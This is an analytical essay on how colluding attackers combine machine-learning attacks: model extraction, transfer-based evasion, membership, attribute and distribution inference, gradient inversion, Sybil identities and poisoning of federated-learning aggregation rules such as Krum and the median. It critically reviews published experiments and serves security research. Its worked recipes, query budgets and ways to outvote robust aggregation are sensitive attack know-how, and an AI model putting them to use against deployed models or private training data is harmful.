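A client with no accomplice involved in training the model has only the access that the service gives. The dosing company might return only "low dose" or "high dose", or it might publish a file with all the model's parameters. More access should make the client more useful to accomplices and less reliant on them, but how much it matters depends on the attack.

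### From a label to the parameters

The table below assumes that the client can send as many queries as its attack needs.

| What the client gets | What it can do alone | What a partner could add | Who is superfluous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label only | Evade or copy the model; test membership slowly | Scores, or a copy of the model | Someone who offers only labels |
| The top few scores | Test membership faster, if the relevant class is among those shown | The missing scores, or a copy | The same |
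| All scores | Test membership with one query per record; infer the makeup of the training data | A copy to use as a stand-in | Someone who offers labels or scores |
| All scores and the architecture | Build shadow models of the right design | A copy, which adds the model's function | Someone who knows only the architecture |
| The parameters | Compute gradients, read internal representations, query without limit | Training records, or facts about them | A model thief |

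The last column follows from Fenaux and Kerschbaum's test of whether an attacker could already compute what a partner offers. Knowing the architecture doesn't really belong in this sequence, because a client may know it and still see only labels.

Duddu and colleagues' table of redundant partners leaves out recipients who see more scores or can send more queries, but these recipients should often need less help too. The older label-only membership attack that Chaudhari and colleagues tested needed about 2,500 queries per record, while a client who sees scores can try a simple attack with one query, and so has little reason to pay for a larger query allowance.

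The names of the access levels can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues note that much of the research on "black-box" attacks assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture, and they mostly assume this themselves when building shadow models. Under the definitions used here, those attackers have grey-box access. A client who sees only the model's outputs may therefore do worse than the published black-box results suggest.

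### One query, many queries or no limit

Duddu and colleagues give the example of someone trying to get malware past a scanner on a particular machine. This attacker may have only one attempt, so they can't adjust the file in response to the scanner's results. A partner with a copy of the scanner could do the trial and error beforehand, and a backdoor trigger would be just as useful.

A client with a fixed allowance of k queries may be able to do the partner's work itself. If copying the model takes q₁ queries and using the copy against the target takes another q₂, the client does not need a thief once k is at least q₁ + q₂, unless it wants to save money or avoid attention.

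A client can have unlimited queries without having the parameters, for example when an app runs a locked copy of the model on a phone. The client could then copy the model at its own pace and would gain nothing from a partner who offered more answers. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's scheme, access to labels or scores includes a counter of the queries left, but access to parameters doesn't.

Duddu and colleagues list one query and a label as the minimum for most attacks, but their own experiments used more. In one test of distribution inference, the attacker recorded the model's loss on 500 images, which requires 500 queries and the model's score for each image's correct class. They also list a single label as the minimum for data reconstruction, but gave the attacker in their reconstruction experiment white-box access. These minimums are therefore little help in judging whether a weak client could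 succeed in practice.

### Stealing a copy first

A client who extracts a copy of a model can gain access that the service withholds. The client can query the copy without limit, get scores even if the service returns only labels, and compute gradients from the copy's parameters. But the results describe the copy, so they are useful only where the target model behaves the same way.

For evasion, the approach goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a 2017 paper by Papernot and colleagues. It has four steps:

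1. The attacker sends inputs to the target and records the answers.
2. The attacker trains a substitute model on those inputs and answers.
3. The attacker uses the substitute's gradients to find altered inputs that fool it.
4. The attacker sends these altered inputs to the target.

The last step depends on transfer, which means that an input that fools one model tends to fool another trained for the same task. Two people can split the work, with a thief doing the first two steps and an evasion attacker doing the last two.

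Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published evasion attacks on image classifiers, focusing on papers from 2022 onwards. The table below shows the average percentage of altered images that the classifiers got wrong. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

| What the attacker has | ImageNet, no defence | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the target, but its training data and method | 72–93 | 93 | 43 |
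| No access to the target, and only unrelated data | – | 47 | – |
| Labels | 99 | – | – |
| Scores | 99 | 100 | – |
| Parameters | 97–100 | 100 | 21–42 |

(The 43% is the average of the five results that Fenaux and Kerschbaum list, although they print it as 47.5%. They set aside one more ImageNet attack without access to the target, which succeeded only 19% of the time on the single network they could compare.)

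Attackers who saw only the labels an undefended model returned could fool it almost every time, so a stolen copy of the model can't raise the success rate much for an evasion attacker who has plenty of queries. The copy mainly reduces the number of queries needed, which matters most to an attacker who has only a few.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer might be easier than researchers had thought. That seems right for undefended models if the attacker has the training data. The attackers in the first row stole nothing and trained their stand-ins on the target's own training data, so an evasion attacker whose partner has that data may not need a thief. A thief is probably more useful when the data is private, as it would be for the dosing model. The lower result with unrelated data fits this idea, but it comes from one custom-built target, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum call it unreliable.

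The results for defended models look similar with and without the parameters, but the attackers faced different models. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also use a score that allows for mistakes the model would have made anyway:

score = (share wrong after the attack)² − (share wrong before it)²

The transfer attack scored 0.167 on average, and the two best white-box attacks scored 0.163 and 0.160. But four of the five models in the transfer test used the same kind of defence. On the fifth, which had trained on altered images in a different way, the attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%, a score of 0.03. The white-box test instead used a dozen models from a public benchmark for robust classifiers. A stolen copy might be a poor substitute for the parameters of a well-defended model, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

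### Stealing a copy to learn about the training data

Duddu and colleagues tested whether extraction also helps distribution inference, using two collections of face photographs, CelebA (about 203,000 images) and UTKFace (about 24,000). The attacker had to infer what share of the training data belonged to a demographic group. In one setting the choice was between 45% and 55%, and in another it was between 47.5% and 52.5%.

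The attackers had black-box access to the target and knew the two candidate ratios. They also had about as many images as the target's training set contained, drawn from the same collection but with no overlap. In the baseline, the attacker trained shadow models without querying the target. In the other tests, the shadow models were surrogates that the thief had trained on the target's outputs. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, with the standard deviation over five runs.

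| Shadow models | CelebA, 45 or 55 | CelebA, 47.5 or 52.5 | UTKFace, 45 or 55 | UTKFace, 47.5 or 52.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 70.0 ± 14.6 | 55.0 ± 18.1 | 55.0 ± 3.1 | 45.5 ± 10.8 |
| Stolen, different architecture | 98.0 ± 3.3 | 96.5 ± 4.2 | 91.5 ± 4.5 | 88.0 ± 7.8 |
| Stolen, same architecture | 99.0 ± 1.4 | 98.5 ± 3.4 | 93.0 ± 7.4 | 92.5 ± 4.7 |

The baseline varied a lot between runs. In the first CelebA test, its standard deviation over five runs was 14.6 points, which leaves an uncertainty of about 6.5 points in the average. The 28-point gain is much larger than that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is unreliable. In the other three tests, the baseline was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the comparison is mostly between an attack that barely worked and one that worked well.

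Using the target's architecture added only 1 to 4.5 points once the thief had copied the model's function, and these differences are small next to the variation between runs. This suggests that an attacker who already knows the architecture would still gain a lot from a thief. (Strictly, a black-box attacker wouldn't know which architecture to use, so the last row assumes either grey-box access or a lucky guess.)

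A bigger problem with interpreting the result is that distribution inference normally needs shadow models trained at both ratios, but a model stolen from the target reflects the target's own ratio, which the attacker doesn't know. Duddu and colleagues don't explain how their stolen models came to represent both ratios.

The thief may have used two sets of query images, one at each ratio, and labelled both with the target's answers, which would be a realistic attack. But if the researchers stole the shadow models from separate targets whose ratios they had set, the attacker had help that a real client wouldn't get. They also don't report how many queries the thief used here, so it's hard to say how many the gain would require.

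A client that has the model's parameters could use the model to label its own images and train the same surrogates, without a thief or any queries to the service.

### What the nearest wrong answer reveals

A client can also learn about the training data from how hard it is to fool the model. For an input x, the relevant distance is

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the model's answer to x + δ differs from its answer to x

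In practice, an evasion attacker changes the input until the model's answer flips, then measures the total change. This may overestimate d(x), because the search can miss a smaller change that would also have flipped the answer.

The distance is evidence of membership because training pushes the model towards the correct answer on each training record, which tends to move the decision boundary away from that record. Suppose two similar patients both get the low dose, but the model trained on only one of them. It might take a larger change in blood pressure to change the model's answer for that patient. The evidence is imperfect because a typical patient can be far from the boundary without having been in the training data.

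The same distances can reveal the makeup of the training data if the attacker measures them for many people. A model trained mostly on men has had more chances to fit male records than female ones, so its pattern of distances across the two groups should differ from that of a model trained on equal numbers. The attacker can learn what this difference looks like from shadow models trained at each ratio of men to women.

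Liu and colleagues tested both ideas. Their scheme has preparation, execution and evaluation stages. They used evasion during execution, adding the distances to the outputs that the main attack already collects.

They ran the experiments on CelebA, CIFAR-10 and Places, a set of photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, with three types of network for each. They split every dataset into four parts so that the target and the shadow models each had their own training and test images. They measured distances with gradients for attackers who had the parameters, and with Square for attackers who saw only scores. Square changes random square patches of an image and measures how the scores change. A client who sees only labels couldn't use either method.

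They stopped training a network once it was 25 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on test images. Their ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10 was 90% accurate on training images and 68% on test images. The undefended CIFAR-10 models in the experiments by Duddu and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues were 87% and 92% accurate on test images. A network with such a large gap may expose its members more than one that generalizes better.

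#### Better guesses about membership

The rise in accuracy from 66.4% to 85.1% mentioned earlier was measured on that network, for an attacker with scores and a shadow model. But the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose only from 0.4% to 0.6%. If this attacker tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and accepted only one false accusation, it would find about six members with the partner's help. The help improves the attacker's guesses on average, but the attacker still can't say much about any particular person.

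The table below gives the true-positive rates for all three datasets with ResNet-18, before and after adding the distance, as percentages.

| What the attacker has | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and similar data | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| Scores and some training data | 0.3 → 0.9 | 0.4 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Parameters and similar data | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 87.9 | 0.1 → 50.1 |
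| Parameters and some training data | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.9 → 86.8 | 0.1 → 49.0 |
| Scores and many shadow models (LiRA) | 7.8 → 28.3 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 1.3 → 8.8 |

On CIFAR-10 and Places, the distance was by far the most useful to attackers with the model's parameters, who could compute it without a partner. An attacker with only scores might be more willing to pay for the distance, but it would often help them much less.

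LiRA alone found 12% of the CIFAR-10 members, twenty times as many as the ordinary score-based attack found when given the distance and similar data. A client with enough computing power to train many shadow models may therefore gain more by spending money on training them than on a partner. Distances still helped LiRA in all three of these tests, most of all on CelebA.

The white-box results need some caution. On Places, the attack found between 48.6% and 50.1% of members for all three network types, whichever data the attacker had. For ResNet-18 with some training data, accuracy was 74.3%, almost exactly what an attacker would get by recognising 49% of members with certainty and labelling everything else a non-member. Distances that shift gradually between members and non-members wouldn't normally produce such a clean split. There may be a good explanation, but the experiment may also have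 treated some members differently by accident. It would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on the 88% figure.

The benefit of white-box access also depends on the task, as white-box attackers gained very little on CelebA. For this dataset, Liu and colleagues combined two facial attributes into four classes. They suggest that a change affecting either attribute is enough to alter the predicted class, which makes the distances for members and non-members more similar.

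#### Better guesses about the makeup of the data

To test distribution inference, Liu and colleagues trained target models on data with a 2:8 split in a second property, such as whether a CIFAR-10 image shows an animal. With 100 shadow models, adding distances raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points on CIFAR-10 (from 89% to 96% for ResNet-18), 8 to 9 on CelebA and 2 to 13 on Places, depending on the network.

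Each figure comes from only 100 target models, so seven extra correct answers could partly be luck. The rise in accuracy across all nine combinations is more convincing. On CelebA, though, the attack started at 51% to 54% and reached only 60% to 63%, so a buyer would still get a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

#### Why a stolen copy isn't white-box access

Liu and colleagues left out model extraction because they equate it with gaining white-box access. This overstates what extraction achieves, since the stolen copy's parameters aren't the target's. The attacker trained the copy on the target's outputs for inputs that may not have included the patient whose membership is in question. The copy's decision boundary could therefore be roughly right for most patients without having moved away from that one.

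Evasion can still work despite such differences, because it needs only an input that fools both models. Membership inference depends more on the small traces that individual records leave. Duddu and colleagues cite earlier work in which extraction helped membership inference, so a copy can be useful. But the large white-box gains in the table above came from the target's own parameters, so a client with a stolen copy shouldn't expect gains as large.

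### When can two clients reuse each other's queries?

In an example with invented numbers, a model thief needs the dosing model's answers for 10,000 varied patients. An evasion attacker who wants to change the recommendation for five patients needs 2,000 queries for each, as does a membership attacker who wants to measure the distance for five patients. A fourth client, who wants to estimate the share of men in the training data, needs the scores for 500 varied patients.

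| Pair of clients | Queries if they work separately | Queries if they share | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion and membership attackers, same five patients | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Evasion and membership attackers, different patients | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Thief, and the client estimating the share of men | 10,500 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Evasion attacker passes failed inputs to the thief | 20,000 | 19,950 | 50 |
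| Thief passes the finished copy to the evasion attacker | 20,000 | 10,100 | 9,900 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the clients are interested in the same patients. An evasion attacker's search also produces the distance, so a membership attacker interested in the same patients can use it without querying the service. If they're interested in different patients, the search doesn't help the membership attacker. The two therefore have to compare targets first, which means revealing them to each other.

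In the third row, the 500 patients can be among the thief's 10,000 queries. Those queries then cover one client's whole attack, but the thief still has to make all of them, so the thief would probably want payment.

The fourth row assumes that only ten of the 2,000 variations on each patient can replace one of the thief's own queries, because the rest are too similar. A burst of near-identical queries is also more likely to look suspicious to the service.

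In the last row, the clients don't reuse queries at all. The evasion attacker searches on the stolen copy and uses 20 queries per patient to check the results on the real model. This assumes that every altered record transfers. If only a share p do, and the attacker has to search from scratch for the rest, the expected number of queries per patient is

20 + (1 − p) × 2,000

With p at 50%, the evasion attacker needs about 5,100 queries for the five patients, and the pair saves 4,900 instead of 9,900. The copy saves queries on average as long as p is above 1%, so even a poor copy is worth having if somebody else has already made it. Making one just for these five patients wouldn't be worthwhile, because it takes 10,000 queries, as many as the ordinary search.

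Clients may also be unable to reuse answers that look relevant. A thief who sees only labels can't supply a client who needs scores, although the reverse would work. If the company retrains the model between the two attacks, the old answers may be wrong. An adaptive attacker chooses each query after seeing the last answer, so a partner who can't predict those queries can't collect the right answers in advance. A copy of the model avoids this last problem because it can answer any query the attacker chooses.

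## When does knowledge of the training data make a partner useful?

A client who copies the dosing model, or even obtains its parameters, still doesn't have the patients' records. A partner can supply some of those records, similar ones from elsewhere, or just a fact about the patients, such as the share who are men. The table below shows how a client can use each level of knowledge to train a shadow model.

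| What the client has | Effect on the shadow model | What a partner could still add |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the same kind, such as other heart patients | It learns the same task from similar examples | The right proportions, or real training records |
| The training set's proportions as well | It also learns from the right mix of people | Real training records |
| Some of the training records | It learns some of the same patients as the target | More of the records |
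| All the training records | It can become a near-duplicate of the target | Nothing about the data |

The attacker profile used by Duddu and colleagues has no separate level for knowing the proportions of groups in the training data. Its "no overlap" level assumes that the attacker samples auxiliary data from the same distribution as the training data. Taken literally, this means the attacker can estimate the share of men by counting in the auxiliary data, so a partner who offers that figure would add nothing. The partner matters more to a client who doesn't fit the profile well, such as a hospital that treats mostly women and wants to attack a model trained mostly on men.

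For a model thief, having data similar to the training data seems to matter more than having the training records themselves. In *MExMI*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and extracted it using three sets of 25,000 images. The copy's fidelity was 90.3% when none of the thief's images came from the training data, 91.3% when half did, and 92.3% when all did. In the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues described earlier, replacing synthetic images with similar real ones added about 12 points. A thief with poor data should therefore probably look for records of ordinary heart patients before looking for someone with the training set.

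Having some real training records can save a membership attacker a lot of work by removing the need to train a shadow model. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, attackers with such records queried the target model with known members and known non-members, then trained their classifier on its outputs. This method doesn't require knowing the target's architecture, but the unaided score-based attack on ResNet-18 described earlier did about as badly with such records as without them.

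### A partner who knows the proportions

Liu and colleagues tested distribution inference as a helper for attribute inference. Their attribute attacker trains a classifier on the target's internal representations of people whose sensitive attribute it knows. If 80% of those people are men, the classifier can do well in training by answering "man" most of the time. To prevent this, the attacker samples each group with weight

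c × (1 − p)

where p is the group's share according to distribution inference and c is the confidence of that inference. Suppose the attacker has 800 men and 200 women, and c is 0.95. The weights are 0.19 for men and 0.76 for women, which leaves 152 of each.

A wrong estimate makes the imbalance worse. If the partner reports the ratio backwards, the attacker keeps 608 men and 38 women, so the imbalance grows from 4:1 to 16:1. Low confidence doesn't correct this if the same c applies to both groups, because it shrinks the sample without changing the balance.

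The table shows the accuracy of attribute inference with and without this help, as percentages.

| Dataset and network | Alone | With distribution inference | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, DenseNet121 | 71.2 | 78.0 | 6.8 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 3.6 |
| CelebA, VGG19 | 66.4 | 74.7 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.0 | 89.4 | 39.4 |
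| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 1.6 |
| Places, DenseNet121 | 50.0 | 92.1 | 42.1 |
| Places, ResNet-18 | 50.0 | 89.5 | 39.5 |
| Places, VGG19 | 91.0 | 93.7 | 2.7 |

A partner's help added about four points on average where the attack already worked, and about 40 where the attack scored 50% without help. Liu and colleagues' main example, the 39-point gain discussed earlier, mostly measures the effect of fixing an attack that wasn't working.

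The baselines also don't seem to fail consistently on these datasets and networks. Liu and colleagues give the unaided results again when they report on their chain of three attacks, and four of the nine are different. For VGG19, the accuracies of 66.4%, 90.5% and 91.0% have all become 50.0%. The same attack apparently sometimes works and sometimes fails, so running it again might help as much as finding a partner. The attacker could also balance its auxiliary data without a partner, since it already knows the attribute of everyone in it.

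#### Why proportions say little about one person

Distribution inference helped membership inference much less, as in the rise from 63.1% to 66.9% mentioned earlier. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to calculate how much to raise the scores of records from common groups.

Suppose 80% of the patients in the training data are men, compared with half of other heart patients. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, an attacker who called every man a member and every woman a non-member would be right 65% of the time, but would mislabel half the non-members as members. Knowing the proportions can therefore improve average accuracy without letting the attacker identify anyone with confidence. Two men with the same original score also get much the same adjustment, so the attacker can't use the partner's information to tell them apart.

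The baselines are inconsistent here too. At the same false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio attack found 12% of CIFAR-10 members without help in the evasion tests, but only 0.2% without help in these tests. A partner raised that to 0.4%, but this doubling means little if the same attack can find 12% alone.

### A partner who has reconstructed some records

Duddu and colleagues replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the second attacker's auxiliary data with reconstructed training records, then tested three inference attacks.

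Their reconstruction method, generative gradient inversion, works backwards from a gradient g that a training algorithm computed from a hidden image. The attacker uses a network G that turns lists of numbers into realistic images, and looks for the list z whose image would have produced nearly the same gradient:

min over z of ‖∇ℓ(G(z)) − g‖

Here ∇ℓ(G(z)) is the gradient that the candidate image would produce. The better the match, the more the candidate should resemble the hidden image, though it is rarely an exact copy.

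In the results below, the distribution inference figures are percentages of correct decisions about whether one sex's share of the training data was 50% or the other value listed. The attribute inference figures are AUCs, and the membership inference figures are true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Attack and data | No reconstructions | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution inference, CelebA, 50 or 90 | 63.4 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 87.7 |
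| Distribution inference, CelebA, 50 or 10 | 60.5 | 64.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| Distribution inference, UTKFace, 50 or 90 | 60.3 | 72.5 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| Distribution inference, UTKFace, 50 or 10 | 62.7 | 74.1 | about 76 | about 76 |
| Attribute inference, CelebA | 69.3 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 74.0 |
| Attribute inference, UTKFace | 62.9 | 64.9 | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| Membership inference, one dataset | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
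| Membership inference, another dataset | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The order of the gains makes sense. A slightly wrong reconstruction of a face can still show the person's sex and look like the right kind of photograph. Membership inference depends on traces of one exact record, which an approximate copy may not reproduce.

#### Counting faces instead

Distribution inference gained the most, but a client with these reconstructions might not need the attack. If the partner picked 20 training records at random and reconstructed each face clearly enough to show its sex, the client could count how many were of each sex. Inferring the 90% share whenever 15 or more were of one sex would be right about 98% of the time. The best result in the experiment was 88% and required 128 shadow models.

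Counting would also cope with some bad reconstructions. If each face shows the wrong sex with probability e, a true share π appears as

π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e

When e is 20%, a true share of 90% appears as 74%, while 50% still appears as 50%. The client would need more faces, but could correct the estimate if the partner knew the error rate. A sample that isn't random is harder to correct. If the method reconstructs unusual faces more easily, for example, the client may be confident in a wrong answer.

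The lone attacker in this experiment was also weak. It trained each shadow model on only 200 photographs for 12 passes, and it distinguished two very different mixes with only 60% to 63% accuracy. A better-prepared attacker would have less to gain from a partner.

#### Attribute inference

For attribute inference, the target trained on 1,000 photographs and the partner reconstructed 500 of them. Duddu and colleagues tested the attack on the other 500 and on 500 photographs from outside the training data, so the gains of 4.5 to 4.7 points can't come from recognising the reconstructed people. The researchers describe the gains at 50% and 75% as significant, but don't report a significance test or the variation between runs.

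It's also unclear what the percentages mean. The attacker started with 1,500 auxiliary records, so replacing 75% of them would take 1,125 reconstructions, but the partner made only 500. Duddu and colleagues may have reused reconstructions, or the percentages may refer to the 500 reconstructions, in which case the same gain would have required only 375.

#### Does membership inference gain anything?

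Duddu and colleagues give the membership figures without a unit, but the figures must be percentages, since a true-positive rate written as a fraction can't exceed one. The two datasets are presumably CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Duddu and colleagues used for this attack.

In a test with 1,000 members, the best gain on one dataset raised the number found from about 15 to about 35, and on the other from 25 to 28. Blind guessing would find about ten. The gain of three could easily be chance, while the gain of about 20 is harder to attribute to chance, even though a handful of non-members can shift this score. Duddu and colleagues say they use five runs unless stated otherwise, but don't report how much these figures varied.

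Their unaided attack performed very poorly. Tramèr and colleagues' version of the same likelihood ratio attack found 7% of CIFAR-10 members without poisoning, at one-tenth the false-positive rate. One possible reason is that the attack normally needs some shadow models trained on the record of interest. Here the 64 shadow models were trained on random halves of a 15,000-image pool that initially contained none of the target's training images. The attacker could therefore use them to learn how the target responds to non-members, but not how it responds to these particular members.

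Results on both datasets were worse at 75% than at 50%. Duddu and colleagues suggest that an inexact reconstruction acts like a slightly mislabelled member. Suppose the partner reconstructs a patient's blood pressure as 150 when the real value was 140. A shadow model trained on the reconstruction becomes more confident at 150, but the client needs to know how a model behaves after training on the real record, with 140. If the client treats the two as the same, its idea of a typical member becomes less accurate.

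That probably happens to some extent, but the rest of their explanation fits the numbers less well. They think the benefit levels off after a few hundred records while the errors keep accumulating. If the percentages refer to the 15,000-image pool, even 25% means 3,750 reconstructions, so the attack should already have been getting worse between 25% and 50%. Instead it improved slightly on both datasets. The later decline might come partly from lost data, because each reconstruction replaced a genuine image. A real client could keep its own images and add the reconstructions.

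The client could also compare the reconstructions with the patient it is interested in. A close match would be strong evidence of membership, even without shadow models. Shadow models would be useful mainly for patients the partner had not reconstructed.

#### Where did the partner get the gradients?

These gains depend on the attackers having unequal access. Duddu and colleagues give the first attacker white-box access, including the model's gradients, and mention federated learning as an example. If the second attacker also saw those gradients, it could reconstruct the records itself.

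The partner also has more access than "white-box" suggests. Anyone with the parameters can compute the gradient of a record they already have, but gradient inversion starts from the gradient of a record the attacker has never seen, so someone has to observe that gradient during training. The server could do this in federated learning. Duddu and colleagues classify the experiment as collusion between two attackers of a finished model, but an ordinary client who downloads that model couldn't observe the gradient.

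Other methods might let such a client do so. *Network Inversion for Extreme-Case Training-Like Data Reconstruction* describes a way to use a fully trained classifier to recover data that closely resembles its training records, without observing the training. If that works well, any company that publishes its weights could create many potential partners. Data that only resembles the training records might be enough to help with distribution inference, but membership inference would probably need something closer to the real records.

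### Passing mistakes on

A partner could instead offer a list of training records found by membership inference. The quality of that list depends on how many members there were to find:

share of the list that is right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of members among the records tested, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate. The cautious attack described earlier, with t at 5% and f at 0.1%, was nearly always right about the records it flagged as members, but half of the records it tested were members. If only one record in 100 is a member, about two-thirds of the records the same attack flags are not members. A buyer who adds that list to its auxiliary data as "known members" would train its attack mostly on false labels.

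Xiao and colleagues combined membership inference with model extraction in a way that makes mistakes less costly. The attacker starts with a large pool of images, some of which may be training records, and repeats these steps:

1. Query the target with a small batch of images.
2. Estimate which of them belong to the training data, and give likely members more weight when training the copy.
3. Run membership inference on the copy to find promising images in the rest of the pool, without using any queries to the target.
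4. Choose the next batch from those images.

As the copy becomes more like the target, the membership guesses improve, and better guesses improve the next batch. Mistakes can also carry over from one round to the next, but an image with the wrong membership label still has some use to a thief because it comes with the target's real output. The wrong label only gives the image too much weight.

Xiao and colleagues report a fidelity of up to 94.07% with 16,000 queries, and that 84% of the records identified as members were in the training data, compared with 75% for an earlier attack that needed 150,000 queries. However, the standard pool for CIFAR-10 contained 50,000 training images and 100,000 images from a different collection, so an attack could do well by recognising CIFAR-10 images in general, without detecting which ones the target had trained on. That is useful to a thief, who wants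 images of the right kind, but it wouldn't tell a client which of two similar heart patients was in the training data.

### Making up for missing data

A thief with no suitable data can use the target to create some. *INVERSENET* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a thief who starts with a public dataset and sees only the labels the target returns. The thief first trains a rough copy of the target and uses it to select images that the target probably classifies with high confidence. They then train a second network to turn the target's answers back into images. This network produces one average image for each class, which the thief crops, rotates and blurs to make variations. The thief then queries the target with these images and retrains the copy on the answers.

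Gong and colleagues report closer copies than earlier attacks achieved with the same number of queries. Duddu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reconstruction helps extraction by increasing the overlap with the training data. The attack makes the thief's data more like the training data, but it doesn't necessarily add any real training images. A partner who can produce only an average image of each class could help a thief, but would have little to offer someone asking about one patient, because an average image isn't any one person's record.

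Later researchers have also looked for attacks that need less knowledge of the data. *Marich* (2023) extracts models with public data and then runs membership inference on the copies. In most of the six combinations of model and query data tested, the results on these copies matched the results on the target more closely than did the results on copies made by competing methods. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, train a small number of models to imitate the target directly. They report better results than attacks with hundreds of independent shadow models, using less than 5% of the computation. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime*, use extraction to support membership inference when the client sees only labels, and criticise earlier attacks for relying on knowledge of the training distribution.

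If these methods work as reported, a client with enough queries can learn from the target some of what it would otherwise need from a data partner. The partner would then matter most to a client that has few queries or no suitable inputs to query the target with.

### When much of the data is public

Language models are hard to place on the levels of data knowledge, because a client can often download text similar to the model's training data. Duddu and colleagues give GPT-2 as an example of full overlap, saying that its training data is public. OpenAI collected that data from public web pages but did not release the collection, so an outsider can only approximate it, and partial overlap seems a better description.

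A partner who offers more public web pages adds little to what the client can find alone. A partner can add more if a hospital takes a published language model and fine-tunes it on private medical notes. The client can start its shadow models from the same published weights, so they already share whatever the target learned from public text. But the client has nothing resembling the notes. A partner at the hospital wouldn't have to provide all of them, since even the template the doctors used, or a few typical notes, could help the client write realistic substitutes.

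## What can many coordinated participants, accounts or copy-holders do that one cannot?

In the earlier sections, each partner supplied something the recipient lacked, such as records or a copy of the model. Members of a pooled attack may all have the same access and knowledge, and gain only from their number. That can be enough, because many defences assume a limit on how many parties cooperate. A training rule might cope with 4 dishonest clinics out of 20 but not with 11, and a query limit on each account does little against someone with a thousand accounts.

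### Many people, or one person with many names?

Security researchers call false identities Sybils, after John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Douceur argued that unless a trusted authority vouches for each identity, a system can almost never rule out that one person controls many of them.

Real partners and one person's Sybils can send a server the same updates, but a real coalition has to persuade each new member, while someone with Sybils only has to register again. Real partners can also betray each other, as suspected members of the Storm-2139 network apparently did, and a defender can try to encourage this.

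A defender can limit Sybils by tying each identity to something hard to duplicate, such as a hospital's licence. If 20 licensed clinics train the dosing model together, the company knows that they are 20 organisations, but not whether some are conspiring. A service that accepts anyone with an email address also can't tell how many separate participants it has.

Behaviour can reveal coordination too. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed a defence called FoolsGold, in which the server gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually alike. It assumes that honest clients' updates vary because their data differ, while Sybils with a shared goal push the model in much the same direction. FoolsGold doesn't need a limit on the number of Sybils, but it can miss a lone poisoner, whose updates don't closely match anyone else's. It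 also can't tell Sybils from separate people who follow the same plan, and two honest clinics with similar patients might look suspicious. A defender can therefore use the updates to detect that some clients act alike, but usually needs other evidence, such as payment records, to find out how many people are involved.

### Poisoned updates

In federated learning, a client's update is the change it wants to make to the model's parameters after training on its own data. In the simplest version, the server adds the average update to the model:

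new model = old model + (1/n) × (sum of the n updates)

Blanchard and colleagues showed in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) that a single malicious client can set the average of all clients' updates to any value, because it can cancel the others' updates and add its own. They proposed replacing the average with a rule called Krum. Yin and colleagues analysed two other replacement rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018).

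- The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter's updates.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum selects one client's whole update. If the server expects at most f malicious clients out of n, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the update with the lowest score.

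Suppose 20 clinics train the dosing model and the server is updating a single parameter. Sixteen honest clinics send the values 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and so on up to 1.75, which average 1.00. The other four collude to push the parameter down. The trimmed mean drops four values at each end. Krum is set to tolerate four malicious clients, so it scores each value by its distance to its 14 nearest neighbours.

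| What the four clinics each send | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −199.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 or 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Wildly false values ruin the average but not Krum's result. Coordinated, plausible false values do the most harm to Krum. The four false values form a tight group, which makes the low honest values near them look more central than they are. Krum then selects one of those low values as its update, which is a poor choice even though it comes from an honest clinic.

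The median and the trimmed mean give the same result for both lies. The median depends on how many false values are below it, not on how far below they are. In this example, each dishonest clinic moves the median by about 0.05, so the attackers can do more damage only by recruiting more clinics. Even an error of 0.20 can matter, because the attackers can repeat it in every parameter and every round.

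Each rule has a limit beyond which it can fail much more badly:

| Rule | Most dishonest clinics allowed out of 20 | What can happen beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | One clinic can produce any result |
| Trimmed mean, dropping four at each end | Four | If five send −1,000, one value survives and the result is about −83 |
| Krum | Eight | If the server expects eight, 11 identical false updates all score zero, so one of them wins |
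| Median | Nine | If ten send −1,000, the result is about −500 |

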